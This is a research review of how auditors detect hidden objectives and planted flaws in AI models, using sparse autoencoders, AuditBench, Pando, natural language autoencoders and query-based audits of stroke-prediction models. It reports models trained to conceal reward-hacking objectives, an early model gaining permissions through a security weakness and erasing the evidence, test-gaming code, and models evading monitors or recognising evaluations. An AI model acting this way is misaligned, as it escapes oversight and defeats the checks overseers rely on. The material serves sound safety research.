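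OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can do those tasks without writing down its reasoning, so an overseer needs evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as a record of what the model did or text decoded from its activations.

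## Auditing language models that carry a planted rule or behaviour

A language model's activations can contain information that never appears in its chain of thought. To test whether auditors can use that information, researchers plant a secret rule or hidden goal in a model and give an auditor tools for finding it. Tools that read the model's internals have helped in some of these tests, but usually not by much. Searching the training data or prompting the model in unusual ways has often worked as well or better. A technique Anthropic introduced in May 2026, which translates activations into sentences, has revealed a hidden motive that other tools for reading internals did not, though some of the sentences it produces are false.

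### What an auditor gets from each tool

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of simpler parts called features. It computes

f = ReLU(W x + b), then x̂ = V f + c,

where x is the activation, f lists the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training rewards the network for rebuilding x accurately with few features. Suppose the feature "cars" has the direction (1, 0) and "prices" has the direction (0, 2). The SAE then rewrites the activation (3, 4) as 3 × cars + 2 × prices.

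The features come without names, so each label is a guess at what the passages that activate a feature have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which probably tracks mathematics. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so language models write most of the labels, and other language models grade them. A label can miss what the passages share. A feature can also respond to passages with nothing in common, or two features can split one concept arbitrarily. The auditor gets a list of active features with their strengths and labels, and some of the labels are wrong.

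Circuit tracing links features like these into a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Each arrow in the graph has a weight that estimates how much one feature raises or lowers the next. These graphs can be so large that, in one test described below, the researchers cut them to about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to fit the auditor's input.

Gradient attribution works on words much as it does on pixels, but it returns only one number for each word of the prompt. For a yes-or-no question, the number measures how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is to that word. The method needs no labels, but it can't describe a goal that the prompt doesn't mention.

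### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to identify it.

The objective involved reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. This is good evidence that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate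 habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

| Team | What it had | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Odd replies, then an SAE feature that led to the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no SAEs | Hints in the model's replies, then a search of the data | 10 |
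| 4 | Black-box access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training data (0.01%) were invented documents, but finding one was nearly enough to solve the puzzle. Team 3 had the model's weights but succeeded without using them, by querying the model and searching the data. Team 4 therefore probably failed more because it lacked the training data than because it lacked the weights.

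Team 1's quick win is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviour and went through almost 200 of the features it activated before finding one that responded to text about reward models' errors. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't use the audited model. An invented document came up in 20th place.

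SAEs did better in another case. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes an auditor who wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe turns up only other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward models' errors. The researchers already knew the answer when they tried this, so the example doesn't show that an auditor would have picked out those features from the ones about cooking.

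Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools could in principle help with audits, but that the game did not clearly show whether they are useful in practice. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team. The organisers split it because one member had solved the puzzle before most of the others were awake.

### AuditBench and evidence that auditors don't use

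In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to compare tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained all of them not to admit the behaviour. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

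The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the team counted the audit as a success if any was right. The auditor audited every model 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools prompted the model in unusual ways. In text completion, the model continues ordinary text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of a conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another AI model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results.

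| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |

All of these tools need only black-box access, and the three assisted ones performed best in the study. Their advantage was mainly on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of those audits but helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

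The results for tools that use a model's internals depended on how the team had trained the model. In one of the four training groups, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference in another group and lowered success by three or four percentage points in the other two. SAEs helped little in any group. One of the five tools, which pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because it made the model report faults it didn't have.

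SAEs helped with some behaviours. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With SAE features, several of which concerned regulation and government, it detected the bias in 8. But it did so in 15 with assisted text completion, and also in 15 with assisted prefilling.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output directly for information that would identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the audits, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". They give three reasons for it. First, the auditing agents underused good tools, and in two thirds of the audits that offered text completion they never tried it. Second, some tools distracted the agents. Those that received summaries of earlier automated tests, for example, questioned the model about a third as often. Third, the agents failed to turn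 evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE highlighted a feature about the format of programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The same thing happened with evidence from prompting, so the problem isn't specific to internal tools. It also resembles the hospital experiment, in which clinicians saw heat maps that highlighted bone and still followed the model. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the evidence. The scoring was also generous, because the agent wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses.

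### Pando and the rule for buying a car

When an auditor succeeds using a tool that examines a model's internals, the tool may only have prompted questions that would have worked without it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much such tools add. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules and controlled what the models wrote about their reasons.

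In the car-purchase scenario, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. The description gives ten facts: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. One model's rule was to recommend buying the car if it was used.

A third of the models learned to add a truthful reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used". Another third learned to give a false reason based on facts their rule ignored, such as the car's colour. The rest had no training in giving reasons and often wrote none when asked. The test then worked like this:

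1. The auditor, GPT-5.1, sees ten random cars and the model's decisions about them.
2. It may also see the model's stated reasons or one tool's output for the same ten cars.
3. It writes down what it thinks the rule is.
4. Another model applies the written rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of cars for which this gives the audited model's decision.

Ten decisions are almost enough to find a rule that uses one fact, because an irrelevant two-valued fact, such as a car's colour, would fit all ten by chance only about once in 512 times. Auditors who saw only the decisions scored 94.4% on these rules. Their scores fell to 64.5% on rules that use three facts. Such a rule has eight possible paths through its tree, so ten decisions provide about one example of each.

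The table gives average scores for all rule sizes and all three scenarios in the study (the other two were about policy violations and choosing films). RelP is a version of gradient attribution that borrows rules from LRP, the heat-map method used on the horse classifier.

| Shown with the ten decisions | No reasons | Truthful reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
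| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model gave truthful reasons, reading them worked better than any internal tool. When its reasons were absent or false, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The pattern was the same in the car scenario, where auditors with no reasons available scored 80.6% with RelP, 75.2% with SAE features, 73.0% with circuit tracing and 74.4% without an internal tool. The gains are small, and the averages in the table have margins of error of about two points either way. But the gradient methods also scored higher in the other scenarios, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

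The output for one car shows why the tools differed. The car was a used white BMW from 2016, priced at $37,259, and the model recommended it because it was used. RelP gave the highest score to condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). The strongest SAE features had labels such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Another version of the SAE method kept only features whose labels mentioned any of the ten facts, and those labels included the BMW brand and the car's condition. Both described the car correctly, but they didn't show which fact decided the recommendation.

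Zhong and colleagues confirmed this across 80 car models. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in the SAE methods' scores. The SAE methods therefore mostly showed what information the activations contained, but the auditor needed to know what the model did with that information.

The gradient methods were more useful for finding shortcuts than the scores in the table suggest, because an overseer often needs to know only that a model uses the colour of a car, not the exact rule. When the models gave no reasons, 89.6% of the facts named by auditors with RelP were in the rule, compared with 69.0% for auditors with no tool. Auditors with RelP also found 74.2% of the facts in the rule, compared with 59.3% for those with no tool. With four-fact rules, however, even auditors with RelP found fewer than half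 of the facts.

Simple software with no access to the models' internals did nearly as well as the gradient methods. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten decisions, and combined the predictions of the rest by vote for each new car. It scored 77.1% when the models gave no reasons. It had an advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have, because it was designed for a rule already known to be a decision tree.

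Short rules and clearly labelled facts made these audits easier in some ways, so it is a bad sign that most tools failed. But the audited models had only two billion parameters, and SAEs might do better on a model whose hidden behaviour isn't a rule about facts in the prompt. The auditors also couldn't choose which cars to describe to the model. With that choice, an auditor could describe the same car once as new and once as used, and compare the answers.

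### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an internal tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the extra information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision on a new car, for someone who already has the ten decisions, any stated reasons and the new car's description. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss contains about 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can add anything.

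The proof first shows that the chance of guessing correctly can't rise by more than the tool's output moves the probability of a "yes". It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that movement in terms of the information gained.

A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose the ten decisions leave a 50% chance that the model will recommend a car, and the tool's output changes this to 60% or 40%, equally often. The auditor's best guess is then right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The tool has added about 0.02 nats of information and raised the auditor's accuracy by the full 10 points that the limit allows.

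The actual gain can also be far below the formula's maximum. If the decisions already imply a 90% chance of a "yes" and the tool changes this to 95% or 85%, the tool adds about 0.014 nats of information. The formula would allow a gain of up to 8.5 points, but the auditor gains nothing because they guess "yes" either way.

The limit applies to an ideal auditor who makes perfect use of the other evidence. A real auditor can gain more, because a tool may help them notice something they could have worked out from the ten decisions. So even a large improvement doesn't prove that the tool provided new information, and a fair test has to include a strong auditor who doesn't have the tool.

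AuditBench and Pando both judge a tool by what an auditor achieves with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this kind of standard in December 2025, in its "pragmatic vision" for the field. The team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Pando's results support trying simple methods first, since gradients are much simpler than SAEs or circuit tracing.

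### Turning an activation into text and back

None of the tools described so far gives a written account of a hidden motive. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is meant to do that. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the audited model:

1. Take the model's activation at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
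2. Insert it into the input of the first copy, the verbaliser, which writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only this text to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original activation.
4. Train both copies to make the difference as small as possible.

They measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

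If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The team's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be readable. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be processing at the end of each one, and they trained the verbaliser on these guesses. In early experiments without this step, the text sometimes became garbled even as the score improved.

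The team tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Anthropic reports that when the auditor had no access to the training data, it identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. The researchers trained these SAEs only on general text, whereas the training data for the 2025 SAEs included the invented documents. When the auditor could search the collection containing the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

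This is the best result so far for an internal tool when the auditor has no access to the training data, though the auditor still failed more than 80% of the time. The researchers also had the advantage of reading activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature about reward models' errors. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

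NLAs have also revealed secrets in other models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. The NLA text contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested, even though the verbalisers had been trained on the original models, not these altered copies. However, the verbalisers may have guessed the word from hints in the surrounding text. If so, an auditor might have guessed it too by reading the conversation.

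### In the audits of Claude

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA text mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples strongly support the explanation because they exist whether or not the NLA text was accurate.

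In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Circuit tracing supported this by showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did. SAE features and circuit tracing may therefore be more useful for checking a specific suspicion than they were for finding an unknown rule in Pando.

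The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without mentioning it. In a test of destructive actions while coding, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, but Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it helped researchers find cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model exploited a security weakness to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA text described the clean-up as an attempt to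 avoid detection. The removal was visible in the model's actions, so the NLA contributed an account of the motive, which is much harder to check.

### False statements and false alarms

NLA text often contains plainly false statements. When the model was completing a couplet about a carrot, the text wrongly described a line about a white jacket as part of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. An auditor can catch a false statement about the prompt by reading the prompt, but can't check statements about the model's reasons this way.

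Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction is the wrong evidence that a description is true. A description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations were better than the descriptions at sorting activations into categories.

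*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides more direct evidence from an NLA trained for a small open model, with entirely implausible initial guesses in place of the usual ones. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score therefore can't show that the text is true. The normal procedure starts from sensible guesses, so its output isn't necessarily as bad, but much of that output's plausibility may come from the starting point.

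The best reply is that editing the NLA text can change what the model does. For the carrot couplet, the text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

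In another experiment, the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made the model give odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the team says the model's behaviour here was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

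Another criticism is that researchers have done little to measure false alarms. The repeated auditing game had only one target, which had a hidden motive, so the 12% to 15% success rate doesn't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. As with the highlighted watermarks, the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If 1% of models had a hidden motive, an auditor who detected 15% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 99 false alarms for every 15 correct detections.

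The team included controls when it measured whether the model recognised tests. It examined 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA text for any of them suggested awareness of a test. An error rate of 0.1% per token would therefore flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. In 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic also tended to lower the measured awareness, as expected if the method measures something real.

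These controls make it unlikely that the signs of test awareness were mostly noise. They don't show how often NLA text describes a motive the model doesn't have, because researchers can make a test look more or less like ordinary use but have no equally simple way to vary a motive they didn't plant. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the text and tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

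## Auditing stroke-prediction models by querying them

Claims about a model's motives are hard to confirm, but anyone who can query a model can test a claim about how its output changes with its input. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. In nearly all of the audits, it could only query the models. It found almost every planted flaw, but it also reported many problems that were very small and some that didn't exist.

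### Eight clean models and 24 flawed copies

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. The models used 25 facts recorded when each patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and hours since the stroke. Liu and Yang trained them on the 11,749 patients who joined by March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

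They used four kinds of model:

- **Logistic regression** adds up weighted inputs, here with curves for age, blood pressure and delay.
- **An explainable boosting machine** adds up one learned curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs.
- **Gradient-boosted trees** add up the outputs of many small decision trees.
- **A neural network** had one or two small hidden layers.

One model of each kind predicted death within six months, and another predicted death or dependency at six months. These eight clean models were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. Each was then copied three times, with one flaw added to each copy.

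The models' outputs are log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. A flaw is an amount δ added to that output:

- **Underpredicted subgroup:** δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% drops to 14%.
- **Reversed risk factor:** δ = −2 × (output − output without the factor). If drowsiness used to add 0.8, it now subtracts 0.8.
- **Implausible step:** δ = +1 or −1 for everyone above some cut point. In one copy, the predicted risk of death fell abruptly when systolic blood pressure passed 179.

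### One audit from the first query to the check

In one flawed copy, a neural network gave women with hemianopia (the loss of half the field of vision) too low a risk of death. This affected 8% of the training patients. An audit of this model went as follows:

1. The prompt told Astra what the model predicts and how the 25 inputs are coded. It asked for an explanation of the model, a list of its problems and a list of unexpected relationships. It defined the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted one.
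2. Astra wrote short programs that invented patients and sent them to the model, which returned the log-odds for each. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 such programs, each of which could query many patients.
3. Astra returned its findings in a fixed format that software could read.
4. A program compared the findings with the planted flaw and tested each reported problem on the model.

Made-up outputs for four otherwise identical patients show how queries can expose this flaw.

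| | No hemianopia | Hemianopia |
|---|---|---|
| Man | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Woman | −1.9 | −2.3 |

Hemianopia raises the man's log-odds by 0.6. If it had the same effect for the woman, hers would rise from −1.9 to about −1.3, but the model gives −2.3, which is 1.0 lower. An auditor has to think of combining the two inputs, but 25 inputs form only 300 pairs, so a program can try them all.

Astra reported this subgroup in all three of its audits of the model. A subgroup counted as found if at least half of the patients in either the reported or the planted group were in both, and the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. Liu and Yang set these rules before the first audit.

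### Planted flaws and written descriptions

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

All three misses were on a logistic regression in which the researchers had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest of the planted reversals, but it still changed the predictions for 18% of patients by an average of 0.58 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 30% into 19%.

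Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On the test patients, these formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 would mean they captured all the variation in the models' outputs. A simpler formula that an analyst had fitted scored 0.959. The average error of Astra's formulas was 0.126 in log-odds, which would turn a risk of 20% into roughly 18% or 22%.

These are faithful descriptions, but few people could read them. Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. A high R² also doesn't guarantee that a formula includes the flaw. The analyst's formula had an R² of at least 0.904 on all 32 models, but its only two interactions both involved age, so it couldn't represent a low risk for women with hemianopia.

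Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights available. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison can't show whether the weights help to find one.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study of simulated patients, compared audits that used a network's weights with audits that used only queries. One network had learned from records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found the affected group in all three audits with the weights and in all three with queries alone. Having a tool for running calculations mattered more than having the weights. Without the tool, Astra could read planted relationships from the weights of a network with 353 weights, but not reliably from those of a network with 3,457.

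### Small steps and false reports

Astra reported 1,132 problems in the stroke models, and the program could check 1,089 of them. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail the check, but 60% did.

A reported problem passed the check only if it appeared in the model's average behaviour and was large enough. A reported step, for example, had to change the average output by at least 0.25. If Astra reported that risk jumps by 0.12 at age 73, and the model's average output actually jumped by 0.10 there, the report would fail despite being nearly right.

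The researchers sorted the 655 failures again. In 412 cases, the reported problem was there on average, at half the reported size or more, but below the threshold. In another 79, it was true for at least 5% of patients. They could not find the reported problem in the remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports. Because they chose these categories after seeing the results, the 15% is less firm than the 60%.

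| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Small, or true of some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |

Most of the claimed problems are steps, partly because boosted trees and explainable boosting machines are made of steps. Astra listed about 20 problems per audit for those models and fewer than two for logistic regressions. The overall 15% of claims that were not found therefore mostly reflects steps. Among claims that a risk factor works in the wrong direction, 55% were not found, and at least 21 of the 22 that passed were the planted reversals. A clinician would probably take a wrong-direction claim more seriously than a claim about a small step.

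Astra also listed problems in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. If 20 of 100 models had a serious flaw, an overseer who rejected every model with a reported problem would reject about 19 flawed models and 70 clean ones. Only 21% of the rejected models would be flawed, hardly more than the 20% in the original group.

Checking the reports helps a lot. The planted flaw was the first problem listed in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models, while the first problem passed the check in only 6 of the 24 audits of clean models. An overseer who rejected a model only when its first problem passed would reject about 19 flawed models and 20 clean ones, so about half the rejected models would be flawed. Some of those 20 might still deserve a closer look, since "clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw.

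### True of the model but not of patients

A model learns whatever patterns help it fit its training data, including ones that arose by chance. Suppose 30 of the training patients joined the trial 40 hours after their stroke, and 12 of them died when six deaths would be typical. A flexible model may then predict a higher risk of death for patients who join at 40 hours. An auditor who reports this is right about the model, and the report matters to anyone whose risk the model will predict, but the next 30 such patients will probably die at the usual rate.

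Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models could use readable models to generate hypotheses about the world the data describe. The stroke study tested such hypotheses on later patients. Astra found 601 relationships in the clean models that weren't on a list of established risk factors. A relationship "held" if a regression on the later patients, adjusted for the other inputs, gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

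| Source of the relationships | Number | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reading of the clean models | 601 | 11% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% |
| A regression scan of the training data | 101 | 28% |

The scan had an advantage because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. When the researchers first dropped every relationship that the training data didn't support, the rates were 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. Nineteen different relationships from Astra passed both tests, and the scan had already found 16 of them. In every row of the table, some real but weak effects probably failed because there were too few later patients to detect them.

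Retraining doesn't reliably separate chance patterns from real ones either. In the simulated study, Liu and Yang trained three networks on different resamples of the same patients. The networks shared interactions that the simulation didn't contain.

### How far the stroke result goes

A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But it had large advantages over Astra. It was given a list of established risk factors and used the same measures as the check, while Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and devise its own search. The people who wrote the script knew the three kinds of flaw, and Astra's prompt listed them too, so the study can't show what Astra would find without being told what to look for.

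The flaws were also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the model, because Liu and Yang added them to the output at full strength and with sharp boundaries. A flaw learned from bad data may be weaker. In the simulated study, for example, lowering a group's recorded risk by 3.0 in log-odds lowered the trained network's output by only 1.6.

Every flaw involved inputs that the prompt had named and defined, so the auditor, unlike the engineer who had to discover the hospital's tag in the knee X-rays, never had to discover that a feature existed. The trial is well known, and Astra may have read about its results, though this matters more for the relationships Astra proposed than for the flaws.

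Finally, no clinician read the reports. Hospital clinicians in an earlier experiment followed a biased model even when its heat map highlighted bone, so one correct item in a list of ten or twenty problems might not change a clinician's decision. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each claim before a person reads it.

### Other audits by query

*FIND* (2023) tested agents as auditors of functions with known answers, giving them black-box access and scoring their descriptions of the functions. More recent studies are closer to real audits and help show when queries are enough.

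In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws in small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. With at most 150 queries, Claude Opus 5.5 found all four cases in which a network had failed to learn a rule, as well as a shifted safety threshold. It also cleared the one healthy network it queried. When it instead read the weights, without tools, it found 16 of 18 flaws but cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer.

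Queries found only one of three hidden triggers. The networks with these triggers wrongly approved requests with a missing structure when the tumour target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, which is 1.25% of the possible range. If an auditor makes 40 such requests at random volumes, the chance that at least one falls in that window is only about 40%. Nusrat and Nusrat also wrote the correct rules as code and compared them with each network's decisions on about 400,000 requests. This separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second, but nobody can write such rules for stroke deaths.

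Auditing by query also depends on honest answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained networks to audit small classifiers. Extra queries and computing power helped the networks estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups more than access to its internals did. But when a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's output for a different input, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. Access to the internals then helped substantially. The stroke audits did not face this problem because the researchers controlled the tool that returned the answers.

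Even an honest developer may object to an audit this thorough, because a formula that captures 97.6% of the variation in a model's outputs is close to a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) warns that some query-based audits amount to reconstructing the model.

### Free text and images

With a table of 25 inputs, an auditor can list everything that might matter and change one entry while holding the rest fixed. Free text can't be broken into such a list, and rewording a prompt to change one thing often changes others. Generative models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single striking answer may not reflect a pattern.

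*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI auditors report false patterns. The auditors looked for patterns such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or scenes in which an image generator favours cats of one colour. Depending on the method, between 40% and nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false.

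The team reduced this with a statistical filter. It gives each suspected pattern a score that averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. Out of K suspicions, it reports the k with the highest scores, where k is the largest number for which the lowest reported score is at least

K / (k × α),

and α is the tolerated share of false reports. With 20 suspicions and α = 0.1, a single report needs a score of 200, while five reports each need at least 40. The filter brought false reports down to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true ones on average. Madras and colleagues developed a version that finds more true patterns at the same target, though they caution that a pattern may not hold for prompts written in another way.

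Images are difficult to audit this way because the features that matter are spread over thousands of pixels, and an auditor needs another AI model to change them. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced an editor that adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray. Radiologists judged 93% of its images realistic. But for most diseases other than an enlarged heart, the editor also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the images. When an edit raised a classifier's scores for several diseases, Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign of shortcuts, but some of the rise may have been a correct response to the enlarged heart.

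*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also describes how an altered image may reflect the classifier, the tendencies of the image generator or side effects of the search that produced it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares the altered images with controls that have harmless changes, such as a flip, but keep the suspected shortcut intact. This shows whether the classifier reacts to any change at all, but it can't rule out unwanted changes that only the generator makes.

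An auditor can also stop too soon. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent generate and edit pictures to find what image models relied on. When a model needed two features together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent identified both in four of five models. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Similarly, if an X-ray model reports disease when it detects either a lesion or a hospital tag, an agent that has confirmed the lesion might never test the tag.

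## Credit, medicine and EU law: deploying models on the strength of explanations

Some laws call for explanations whether or not anyone has audited the model. A US lender must give reasons for refusing credit, and a person in the EU can demand an explanation of some automated decisions. US medical software can avoid regulation as a medical device partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The credit rules and EU data protection law require the explanation to be true, but none of these laws sets a test for whether it is faithful. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is a good reason to deploy a model.

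### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

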